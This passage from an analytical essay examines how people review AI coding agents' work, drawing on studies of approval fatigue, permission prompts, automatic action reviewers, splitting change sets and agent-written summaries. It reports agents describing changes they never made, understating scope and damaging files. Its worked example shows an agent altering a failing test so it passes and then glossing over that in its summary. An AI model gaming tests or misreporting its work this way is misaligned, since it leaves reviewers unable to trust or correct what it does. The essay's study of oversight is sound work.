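| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review, first and last tenths | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median time from opening to review, first and second halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

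52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. The rise in approvals was largest for Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. The changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The median size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so the rise wasn't simply due to smaller pull requests.

While the approval rate for agent-written pull requests rose, the rate for human-written ones in the same projects fell. In January, reviewers approved human-written code 37.8% of the time and agent-written code 30.7% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code was 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agent-written code, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about all code. Yu and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern fits "reflexive habituation under growing workload" better than justified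 trust alone.

The evidence that approvals rose is convincing, but the evidence that habituation caused the rise is much weaker. The study did not measure code quality, and all of the agents were updated during those months, so their code may have improved. The comparison with human-written code doesn't help, because approvals would also have risen only for the agents' work if reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. That comparison also relied on the AIDev sample of human work, which turned out to include work by bots and agents.

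Yu and colleagues argue that approval rose with each reviewer's experience, not with the calendar date, which would be evidence against better agents as the cause. But a reviewer's experience grows over time, so the two effects are hard to separate, especially when the median reviewer had only 17 reviews. Approval could also rise with experience because the code improves, as a team learns which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them.

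The approval rate can also rise without a drop in scrutiny, because it counts reviews and one pull request can receive several. Even in the last tenth, 52% of reviews were comments that neither approved the pull request nor requested changes. If a reviewer comments on one pull request three times and then approves it, a quarter of those reviews are approvals. If they comment on the next one only once before approving it, half are. The approval rate doubles, even though the reviewer approved both pull requests and may have read them with equal care.

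The strongest evidence for habituation has the same problem. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments (a correlation of −0.556). But approvals generally carry fewer comments than reviews that point out problems, so a reviewer who approves a larger share of changes would comment less whether the cause was carelessness or better code.

The longer wait is even weaker evidence about reading, because it runs from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review and so includes time in the queue as well as time spent reading. Yu and colleagues suggest that the queue grew while active reading shrank, which is plausible, but they didn't measure active reading.

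The sample is also self-selected, because people chose whether to keep reviewing agents' work. Those who grew more disappointed may have stopped before their tenth review, leaving a group more likely to become approving. The jump from 27.9% to 42.4% may also partly compare different people, if the last tenth contains mainly those with very many reviews. Comparing halves avoids this second problem, so the 6.7-point rise it shows is the safer figure to quote.

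The agents have improved a great deal since July 2025. Better agents make reduced scrutiny easier to justify, but they also make defects rarer, and searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. We can't tell from the 2025 data which effect is larger now.

### What would separate habituation from justified trust

Planting defects would show whether reviewers still find them, but a lower detection rate would not show why scrutiny fell, because a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent also reads less and misses more. The explanations are easier to tell apart by what makes scrutiny fall and what restores it.

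| What to observe | Justified trust | Habituation | Backlog pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of submitted changes that are bad | Has fallen | May not have fallen | May not have fallen |
| Reading of high-risk changes | Stays close | Declines with the rest | Declines when the queue is long |
| After the agent gets visibly worse | Reading soon increases | Reading stays light | Depends on the queue |
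| After the queue clears | No change | No change | Reading recovers |

Filling in the first row requires someone other than the usual reviewer to examine a random sample of changes from each period, including approved ones, without knowing when the agent wrote them. The second row requires a record of active reading time and a risk rating made before the review. An organization could test the third by switching randomly chosen teams to a different agent and observing how quickly their reviewers notice any difference in quality.

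Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals, and argue that the practical outcome is the same whatever causes scrutiny to fall. That seems wrong. Making people read every change closely again would waste their time if the agents have earned their trust, and a warning about complacency doesn't give reviewers more time to get through a long queue.

### Approval rates for permission prompts

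People answer coding agents' permission prompts far more often than they review change sets, and developers of these agents have published acceptance rates for the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of them and called the loss of attention "approval fatigue". Anthropic later reported 97%. The two figures may cover different users and commands, so the increase doesn't prove that people became less careful.

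An approval rate that high doesn't prove that users are careless either. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the Codex agent's requests to act outside a restricted environment. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar system at Cursor that blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. Claude Code's users reject 3%, which falls between the two. The systems handle different mixtures of actions, but most requests are evidently harmless.

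Review prevents harm only if people reject the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's test, the automatic checker blocked 89% of these commands, most of which people had approved. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

Users often find ways to avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that treats those approvals as the user's preferences could grant further, lasting permissions because the user was tired.

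Reading an approval prompt helps little if the prompt doesn't explain what the command would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved a prompt of this kind. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the user can't see what the script contains. In the inequality, d is then close to zero, so clicking "yes" without reading barely reduces detection. A clearer prompt would help such a user more than a reminder to concentrate.

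Users seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and Anthropic found that this share grew with experience. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users had stopped approving each step but intervened more often when they saw something they wanted to change. Their approvals alone would wrongly suggest that they had stopped paying attention.

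## Splitting and ordering a large change set

Before a team reviews a 4,000-line change set from an agent, the agent or a developer can split it into smaller pull requests or reorder the files so that the reviewer sees the important ones first. Neither step by itself reduces the number of lines to read.

### Where to divide

Agents and people both combine multiple tasks in a single change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), a study of agents' pull requests on GitHub, found that nearly 40% did so and that "too large" was among the three most common reasons for rejection. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) examined 453 human-written changes to four open-source projects and found that 17% addressed more than one issue, ranging from 8% to 29% by project. They counted individual commits, which are usually smaller than pull requests, so the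 two figures don't show that agents combine tasks more often than people do.

The most obvious way to divide a change set is by purpose, with a bug fix in one part and a new feature in another. The reviewer can then check each part against its purpose, and the team can accept the fix while rejecting the feature. A team can also divide by dependency, keeping together the lines that affect one another and putting the code that defines a function before the code that uses it.

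Separating mechanical edits from edits that alter behaviour also helps. Renaming a function used in 300 places changes at least 300 lines, none of which should affect behaviour. A reviewer scrolling through them can easily overlook one changed condition. In an example from Tao and Kim, a developer described a change only as synchronizing the code with another branch, but it included a one-line fix for a missing parenthesis that had reversed the outcome of a test.

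Careful authors also divide their work into commits, the saved steps on a branch, which a reviewer can read one at a time. Colyer (2015), in *Helping Developers Help Themselves*, mentions research showing that the people who merge pull requests strongly prefer well-organized commits. According to *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), agents' pull requests differ from people's most clearly in commit structure and the range of files touched, and relatively little in the number of changed lines. A reviewer used to a colleague's commits may therefore find an agent's harder to follow.

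When the parts depend on each other, a team can submit them as stacked pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. Suppose an agent adds gift cards to an online shop. The first pull request adds a database table for the balances, the second adds the code that spends a balance, and the third adds gift cards to the checkout page. Each diff shows only that pull request's own changes. Reviewers can start on all three at once, but the team merges them from the bottom up. If a reviewer wants the table changed, the agent may have to revise both of the pull requests above it. That is little work for an agent, but someone may have to review both again.

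Dividing the task before the agent starts avoids having to untangle the result. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* recommends giving an agent a small, self-contained task, or structuring a broad one to produce a sequence of smaller pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* also advises narrow tasks, because projects merged agents' larger changes less often. This doesn't prove that splitting would get more work merged, since large tasks are probably also harder for agents to do well.

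### How software can untangle a change

If the agent has already submitted a tangled change, software can suggest how to divide it. The method by Tao and Kim starts from the set of changed lines and works out which of them belong together:

1. It compares the old and new code as text, and again as syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code and ignore its spacing. Lines that differ only as text are formatting changes, and all of these go into one part.
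2. It traces backwards from each changed line to find the code that can affect the values there. If that code includes another changed line, the two lines are related.
3. It looks for similar edits, such as new functions with similar names or the same alteration to several statements. In one change, a developer made five functions return a copy of their data instead of the original. None of those lines affected another, but all five served the same purpose.
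4. It puts related lines into the same part. Two lines also end up together if a chain of related lines connects them.

The last step limits how much the method can help with a large agent-written feature. If line A is related to B, and B to C, all three stay together even when A and C aren't directly related. The method can separate a feature from an unrelated bug fix, but a 1,500-line feature whose pieces all depend on one another would stay in one part. Someone who understands the design would have to choose where to split it.

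Tao and Kim tried the method on the 78 changes they had found to contain more than one issue. In 54 of them (69%), it produced exactly the division that three human evaluators had agreed on. Its mistakes included separating two functions that belonged together, because neither used the other and their names were too different.

One of the successful divisions exposed a real bug. A developer had renamed a parameter but left the old name in the line that used it, so calling the function no longer changed the setting. The method put the faulty line in its own small part, separate from the work the developer had described. The developer soon fixed the bug and noted that no test seemed to catch it.

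Microsoft researchers developed a similar tool, ClusterChanges, which Barnett, Bird and colleagues (2015) describe in *Helping developers help themselves*. It divides a change set by linking definitions to the code that uses them. Tao and Kim point out that it considers only added and modified lines, whereas their method also handles deletions. Developers who tried ClusterChanges found its divisions helpful, according to Colyer, but we can't tell from their opinion whether they caught more defects.

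Both tools are more than ten years old, and newer proposals for agent-written code have yet to show comparable results. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), for example, proposes a "diff-map" for large changes. An AI reviewer would attach its comments to the map, so a person could check each reported defect in the context of the functions around it. The diff-map is a design for a future system, and it is not yet known whether reviewers would find more defects with it.

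### Whether reviewers do better with separate changes

Tao and Kim also tested whether their divisions helped reviewers. They asked 18 computer science students to review 12 changes, six in each of two sessions. Each student saw one set of six divided into parts and the other listed file by file, as usual. The students answered questions about what each change did and, in some cases, whether anything was wrong with it. They scored an average of 9.40 with the divided changes and 7.94 with the ordinary ones, a statistically significant difference.

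The students also spent longer on the divided changes, averaging 40.6 minutes compared with 35.9. They scored 18% higher but took 13% longer, so they gained only about 5% more points per minute. The difference in time could be due to chance, but the extra time may explain some of the benefit. The test used only changes that the software had divided correctly. A team that relied on the software would also get some bad divisions, which might confuse reviewers.

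An experiment that counted defects had a less favourable result. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), di Biase and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review changes to a small arcade game. Each participant first added three features to the game to learn how it worked. The change under review was about 100 lines long, covered seven files and contained three seeded defects. It combined new behaviour for one of the enemies with a refactoring that moved shared code into one place. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and the other half received them separately.

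| | One tangled request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

The only statistically significant difference in the table is in false alarms, where a reviewer reports a defect that doesn't exist. One participant reviewing the tangled request objected to a variable that seemed unused but controlled how many times a loop ran. Fewer false alarms would be useful in work with agents, because an agent might follow a mistaken instruction and break correct code. However, di Biase and colleagues did not adjust for making several comparisons, and the difference in false alarms would no longer be significant after a strict adjustment for the first three rows.

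Participants in the two groups understood the purpose of the changes about equally well. Most in each group answered the questions correctly, which left little room for splitting to help.

The two experiments are compatible. Tao and Kim mainly measured comprehension, and each student reviewed both kinds of change, so differences in ability mattered less. With only 14 people in each group, di Biase and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate improvement in defects found. Participants with separate requests also had to close one before opening the other, and they tended to take longer to find their second defect, though this could be chance. There is some evidence that a good division helps people understand a change, but none that it helps them find more defects.

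Neither experiment resembled the review of a huge agent-written change set. The changes Tao and Kim used averaged 38 lines. They suspected that splitting might help more when a change is too large to keep in mind, but left that question for later research.

Splitting doesn't seem to speed up merging either. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi, 2022) examined 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects in ten programming languages and found no relationship between a pull request's size and the time it took to merge. An analysis of 401,790 reviews from two other platforms gave the same result. Some earlier studies found that smaller changes were faster, but several of them covered only one or a few projects.

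Time to merge includes waiting for a reviewer, which can last much longer than the reading, so a small change can be quicker to read than a large one even if both take equally long to merge. These waits can add up for teams that use stacks. If a team reviews a five-part stack one part at a time, and each part waits as long as the whole change would have, the last part merges after five waits.

### The reading time for a 4,000-line change

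Suppose an agent renames a function that a shop's software uses everywhere, reformats the files it touches, and changes how the shop calculates refunds. The change set has 4,000 lines, of which 2,500 are mechanical and 1,500 alter behaviour. A reviewer reading at the traditional rate of 200 lines an hour would need 20 hours to read all of it.

The agent resubmits the work as one mechanical part and five parts of 300 lines each. For the mechanical part, the reviewer reads the rule, which is to rename the function everywhere and then run the formatter. An ordinary refactoring tool, separate from the agent, applies the same rule to the old code, and the reviewer compares its output with the agent's. The reviewer reads only the lines that differ, so if the outputs are identical, nobody has to read the 2,500 lines. This should take about half an hour.

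The other five parts take an hour and a half each, or seven and a half hours together. The total is eight hours, 12 fewer than before.

| How the team reviews the change | Mechanical lines | Other lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pull request, every line read | 12.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 20 hours |
| Several pull requests, every line read | 12.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 20 hours |
| One pull request, mechanical lines checked by rule | 0.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 8 hours |
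| Six pull requests, mechanical part checked by rule | 0.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 8 hours |

The whole saving comes from checking the 2,500 mechanical lines against a rule instead of reading them. The number of pull requests doesn't change the total, but splitting makes the check easier to set up, because the tool's output should then match the agent's part exactly.

Few reviewers would spend 12.5 hours reading renamed functions. If they skimmed those lines at 1,000 an hour, the undivided change would take ten hours, and the rule check would save only two hours. The rule check would still be more reliable, because a skimming reviewer can easily miss the one line that doesn't fit. In the bug that Tao and Kim's method exposed, a refactoring tool would have renamed the parameter in both places, so its output would have differed from the developer's code at the faulty line.

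The reviewer can also use the time saved to read more closely. A reviewer who spreads eight hours evenly over all 4,000 lines reads 500 lines an hour and, under the illustrative model of reading speed, would find about 33% of the defects. Once the mechanical lines are dealt with, the reviewer can read the other 1,500 lines at 200 an hour within the same eight hours and find about 63% of the defects in them.

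The rule check can miss an error that the refactoring tool and the agent both make. For instance, both may overlook a function's old name where it appears as plain text, such as in a settings file. Their outputs would then match, but the program would fail. The team still has to run its tests, and somebody has to decide whether the rename was a good idea. Some teams might let software approve the mechanical part without a person, depending on how they sort changes by risk.

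### The drawbacks of splitting

The reviewer in the example gives six approvals instead of one. If repeated approvals make the reviewer less careful, smaller parts may lose some of their benefit. Every part also needs a description and a test run, and the program has to work after each merge. An agent may have to write temporary code to keep it working between merges, which adds lines to review.

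Some defects, like the swapped arguments in the experiment by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, are visible only to someone who compares a function call with its definition. If each of these two lines is equally likely to be in any of the five 300-line parts, there is an 80% chance that they are in different parts. A reviewer who reads the definition on Monday may have forgotten it by the time they read the call on Thursday, or two reviewers may each see only one of the lines.

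Splitting a change by dependency reduces this risk by keeping related lines together, but the parts of a single feature always connect somewhere. One person should therefore review those connections before the last merge, even if colleagues reviewed some of the parts. Tests that run the complete feature can also catch defects in them. Agreeing on the overall design before merging the first part also helps, because a reviewer who finds a basic mistake in the fifth part will be reluctant to undo the other four.

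Agents can also produce dependent changes faster than a team can merge them. In the study by Newman and colleagues, one interviewee's team had so many open pull requests that depended on each other that nobody could tell how merging one would affect the others. A stack at least makes the order explicit, but agents working in parallel may be working without information about each other's changes.

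### Limits on size

A team can force authors to split their work by blocking any pull request above a certain size or complexity. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of respondents had used such a cap or seen one used, and 11% put it among the two most helpful strategies they knew from experience. More respondents, 41%, had used or seen a rule that authors should review their own work before submitting it, and 27% ranked it among the top two.

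Caps look better among respondents who had experienced them. About three in five of those respondents put caps in their top two, close to the two thirds for self-review. These are rough calculations from rounded percentages, and respondents who had seen only two strategies had little to choose from. Newman and colleagues caution that the survey measured what developers considered helpful, not whether review improved.

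Limits on patch size vary a lot between projects. Kudrjavets and colleagues quote guidance for Linux that a patch "cannot be bigger than 100 lines" and Google's advice that 100 lines is reasonable and 1,000 is too large. Other projects ask only for a reasonable size.

A size cap makes the author, or the author's agent, responsible for making a change reviewable. But a simple line limit would block the harmless 2,500-line rename and let through a 300-line change to the payment system. An agent that must stay under the limit might also split a feature at arbitrary points, scattering related lines across several parts. A team that wants a cap should exempt mechanical edits that pass a rule check, and require each remaining part to have a purpose the author can state in one sentence.

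### The order of files

Even a 300-line part may cover several files, which GitHub lists alphabetically, and many reviewers follow that order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, reviewers started with the first file shown, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one listed. When a change contained both tests and production code, reviewers were about half as likely to discuss the test files as the production files.

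The best evidence that position affects what reviewers find is still the 106-person experiment in *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022). The change had five files of similar length. For one group, the first file had a condition that left out a case mentioned in the documentation, and the last file lacked a "break" statement, so the program ran on into code meant for other cases. For the other group, the two files swapped places.

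| Defect | Found when its file was first | Found when its file was last |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case in a condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the missing case was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding this defect were 64% lower when it was in the last file. Later papers have wrongly repeated this as 64% less likely. Odds are the number of participants who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, and the share who found it fell by about two fifths.

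Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Afterwards, about three quarters said that a defect's position had not affected whether they found it. A reviewer who feels equally careful throughout may therefore be mistaken.

Fregnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files that appeared later drew fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. The correlation was weak, at about −0.2.

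Moving one file to the top moves another down, but the experiment suggests that the order can still affect how many defects reviewers find overall. Participants found 52% of all the defects when the file with the missing case came first and 44% when it came last. That gap could be due to chance, but a real difference would make sense if some defects take more concentration to find than others.

Two 2026 papers by the same three researchers look at file order on a larger scale. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues checked whether files later in a pull request were more likely to need a bug fix afterwards. The share of files that needed one rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This is a very small effect, and pull-request size may explain much of it. A file can be thirtieth only in a pull request with at least 30 files, and in the same data more than 59% of files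 in the largest pull requests later needed a fix. Alphabetical order also tends to put certain kinds of file last, and those may differ in how often they need fixing.

In the other paper, *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 1,355 developers, of whom only 10.2% considered alphabetical file order the best. More than half (57.6%) said it made them switch context more often, and 63.9% worried that it might cause them to miss bugs or were unsure whether it did. Two thirds wanted files grouped by dependency or an order they could customize. Because the survey measured opinions, it can't show that another order would help reviewers find more defects.

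An experiment on alternative orders did not settle this. In *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had proposed that a good order keeps related pieces of a change close together and gives the reviewer information before they need it. For example, if pieces A and B are related and C is not, A-B-C should be better than A-C-B. Baum and colleagues tested the idea in the same experiment that compared small and large changes, arranging the two larger changes in orders that their theory rated as among the best or the worst possible. Some of these orders kept each file together, and others mixed pieces of different files.

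The better orders did not reliably make the 50 participants faster or help them find more defects. The results leaned in the direction the theory predicted, but the experiment had fewer participants than Baum and colleagues had calculated they needed. If even the worst orders do no obvious harm, the benefit of an ideal order is probably modest for changes of a few hundred lines.

Other proposals put the largest changes first. According to Rahman and colleagues, *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) found that sorting files by the size of the change places error-prone files earlier than alphabetical order does. Together with the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, this is a reasonable argument for showing the riskiest files first, although nobody has shown that doing so increases the total number of defects found.

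Reviewers can open the riskiest file first, or come back to the last files after a break, without new software. Fregnan and colleagues also suggest that code authors tell reviewers where to start. An agent could easily do this, but it may not detect which of its edits is wrong, and its advice could leave the faulty file until the end.

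## Summaries and AI review comments as guides for the reviewer

An agent that tells reviewers where to start usually also summarizes its work, and an AI reviewer may comment on the change before any person opens it. The summary and the comments can direct a reviewer to the lines that most need attention, but a reviewer in a hurry can also read them instead of the code.

### Author annotations at Cisco

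In about 15% of the reviews in the 2006 Cisco study, the human authors had added notes for the reviewers beforehand, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. AgileConnection's article gives two opposite explanations. Authors may have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while explaining the code. Or the notes may have narrowed the reviewers' attention, so that if a note said a line calls a certain function, the reviewer checked that it did but not whether it should.

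The number of defects found fits either explanation. Suppose a group of changes normally contains 20 defects and reviewers find eight, but in a similar group with notes they find only two. The authors may have fixed 15 beforehand, in which case the reviewers found their usual 40% of the remaining five. Or all 20 may still be there, and the reviewers found only 10%.

To choose between the two explanations, Smart Bear's analysts read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews. They clearly favoured the first, because many reviewers had argued with the notes or considered effects elsewhere in the program. The sample covered most of the annotated reviews, since only 15% of the 2,500 reviews, or 375, had notes. But a reviewer who only matched the notes to the code would have left no discussion for the analysts to read. Authors who wrote notes may also have been more careful or had simpler changes.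 To settle the question, the analysts would have needed to count the defects that reviewers missed.

Even if the analysts were right about Cisco, the benefit came from authors rechecking their own work. A developer who asks an agent to write the notes skips that step. The agent may catch some mistakes while writing them, but the developer learns nothing from it, and the notes can still narrow the reviewer's attention.

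### What descriptions are known to do

The description of a pull request is the modern equivalent of those notes. In *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) found eight recommended elements in 22 guides, such as the purpose of the change, an explanation of the code and the kind of feedback wanted. They then looked for six of them in about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects. The data ends in 2019, so people wrote nearly all of these descriptions.

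Most elements of pull request descriptions had little or no relationship with how the review went. The main exception was a request for a particular kind of feedback, which appeared in only 16% of descriptions. Pull requests with such a request drew more comments, took slightly longer to close and had 64% to 72% higher odds of being merged. If 80% of other pull requests were merged, about 87% of these would be. Authors who make such requests may simply be more engaged, but the request itself plausibly gives reviewers something to think about.

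Agents write pull request descriptions in distinct styles. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) compared the five agents in the AIDev dataset. Codex used the most headings and lists, Copilot included many blocks of code, and Cursor wrote polite plain text. More structured descriptions were associated with faster responses and completion. Watanabe and colleagues suggest this may be because clear organization helps reviewers.

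That explanation is doubtful because Codex, the agent with the most structured descriptions, had a median pull request closing time of 0.02 hours (about 72 seconds). The headings can hardly have saved much reading time for developers who merge its work that quickly.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, tried to predict which AIDev pull requests would be merged. Description features contributed less than 1% of their models' explanatory power for both agents' and people's pull requests. Submitter attributes contributed 76% for agents' pull requests, largely because submitters often merged their own. However, the description features included simple counts of words and lines, so the result is weak evidence about whether the descriptions were accurate or useful.

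None of these studies measured whether a description helped reviewers find defects. A persuasive description could get bad code merged faster, which would count as a success by these measures.

### When the description doesn't match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, measured how often agents' descriptions disagree with their changes. They gave each of 23,247 pull requests a score:

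score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The first term, scope, compares the length of a pull request's description with the amount of code changed. The second checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, were modified. The third checks whether the description's wording fits the type of task. 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below 0.61, which counted as a serious mismatch.

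The true rate is probably higher. In a test on 600 pull requests that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, the score found only 55% of the serious mismatches, and 26% of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. It also can't detect a false claim about what the code does. If a description says that the shop now rejects expired coupons but the code accepts them, the length, file types and task type could all still match.

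Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4%, the agent described changes it hadn't made. Another 22% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text. Understatement is probably the most dangerous for review because a reviewer has no reason to look for a change that the description leaves out, whereas one who looks for a promised change will notice that it's missing.

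Developers merged only 28.3% of the seriously mismatched pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, so it is limited evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions. Copilot produced more than half of the mismatches, and developers merged just eight of its 234. For the other four agents together, the published figures imply that developers merged about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. Most of these mismatches didn't stop a merge, although some of the code may have been fine despite its description.

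### Why the author agent leaves things out

An agent writes its summary from the same understanding that produced the code. If it misread the request, the summary will repeat the mistake and match the diff, so a reviewer who compares only those two won't catch it. An agent also can't report a side effect it hasn't noticed, and it may leave out one it considers unimportant.

Mistakes in a summary can spread to other tools. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* gives the example of an agent that links a small interface change to an unrelated issue. If the change's author accepts the link without checking it, later tools may summarize the change in the wrong context and assign reviewers with the wrong expertise.

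Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, complains that agents' descriptions are complete but so long that it takes time just to learn what the change is about. Bakker recommends that pull request authors ask colleagues about specific decisions, such as whether a changed default value could cause a failure nobody has considered. The results on feedback requests partly support this advice.

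### A bad summary and a better one

Suppose customers of an online shop complain that discount codes stop working at the start of the day they expire. The shop asks an agent to make the codes last until the end of that day. The agent changes a shared function that decides whether a date has passed. The shop uses the same function to decide when to collect subscription payments, so these now happen a day late. An existing test fails for this reason, and the agent changes the date that the test expects. It then writes this summary:

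> Fixes discount codes expiring too early. Improves date handling, cleans up related code and updates tests. All tests pass.

Apart from the vague claim of improvement, all of this is true. But "updates tests" hides the fact that the agent altered the one test that had caught the problem. A better summary of the same change would be:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Intent | Discount codes should work until the end of their expiry date. |
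| Behaviour changed | Codes now expire at the end of the day, not the start (dates.py, lines 12–20). Subscription payments use the same function and now happen a day later (billing.py, line 88). |
| Decisions made | The day ends at midnight in the shop's time zone. The request didn't specify a time zone. |
| Tests altered | An existing payment test failed. It now expects a date one day later (test_billing.py, line 41). |
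| Uncertainty | Should subscription payments stay on their original date? |
| Files not explained | Seven files in the reports folder, 260 lines in total. |

A reviewer who knows the business could answer the question about payments in seconds. The line references make each claim easy to check, and the last row shows where the reviewer has to read without help.

This format works only if the agent has noticed the effect on subscriptions. The team can rely less on the agent by having ordinary software fill in some of the table. It can list everything that calls a changed function, every test whose expected result has changed, and every file that no claim refers to. The team should copy the intent from the original request, because the agent's paraphrase may repeat any misunderstanding it had.

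The line references add a risk that a reviewer will check each claim against its lines and stop there, as in the pessimistic account of the Cisco notes. The format is reasonable, but it still needs an experiment that counts the defects reviewers find with and without it.

### Where reviewers look after an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested AI review comments in an experiment with 29 experienced developers. They reviewed small programs containing seeded problems, mostly poor structure or documentation, with some logic errors. Developers worked without help, started from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, or started from a review that identified every seeded problem. The researchers had written the complete review themselves but presented it as automatic. They analysed 24 reviews from each of the three conditions.

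| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Review listing every seeded problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT had reported and added few of the seeded ones it had missed. ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the seeded problems on average. If developers had kept those and found half of the others, as they did when working alone, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only 50%. Some of the remaining problems may have been hard for people too, but the AI review probably discouraged developers from searching elsewhere.

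The extra problems developers reported were mostly minor. Developers saved no time, even with the review that listed every seeded problem, because they had to check each comment. However, the experiment was small, and its statistical model is compatible with the ChatGPT review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a given seeded problem.

GPT-4 is long outdated, and a reviewer who follows a better AI misses less by ignoring the lines it doesn't flag. The earlier illustrative model of reading speed shows how much the AI's quality matters. Suppose a reviewer has an hour to read 400 lines, and an AI reviewer flags 100 of them. The reviewer can read all the lines at the same speed, spend 40 minutes on the flagged lines and 20 on the rest, or read only the flagged lines.

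| Share of defects in the flagged lines | Even reading | Mostly flagged lines | Only flagged lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (no better than chance) | 39% found | 33% found | 22% found |
| 50% | 39% found | 47% found | 43% found |
| 80% | 39% found | 63% found | 69% found |

In this model, concentrating on the flagged lines helps once they contain more than about 36% of the defects. Ignoring the other lines is best only if the AI is very good at choosing which lines to flag, and the reviewer then misses every defect in the lines they ignore.

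Existing comments don't always narrow a reviewer's search. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Calikli and Bacchelli ran an experiment with 85 developers, some of whom could see an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. They concluded that such comments reminded people of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked, and had no effect on whether they found other types of bug. A comment about one bug may prompt a search for similar ones, whereas a full review with nine findings can seem complete. That would explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in their code and in who had supposedly written the comments.

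Tufano and colleagues inferred reviewers' focus mainly from the lines they commented on, so they may have missed lines that reviewers read without commenting. Eye tracking would help detect these. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking on reviewers, but to test the effect of labelling code as AI-generated, not the effect of AI review comments.

### What developers report about AI review

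By the summer of 2026, AI review was routine at the company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, where 82% of respondents had personally used it. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews, 4% said it had made their reviews worse, and 68% said it had made their reviews faster.

Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. AI review may still save time, since those reviewers might have been even further behind without it, but the result suggests that adopting it isn't enough to clear a backlog.

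Almost half of respondents (46%) worried at least half the time that their review was insufficient after relying on AI. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues that often, and a similar share found the comments too long or complex. One interviewee described comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense, and said that authors had introduced new problems by following them.

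The most common use of AI, at 79%, was to understand a pull request and guide the review. AI generated comments for 46%, who chose which to post, while 23% had it post comments automatically without editing. When a change had AI comments from other people, 89% of respondents said they had checked whether the comments were valid. Checking comments removes false alarms but doesn't reveal problems the AI missed.

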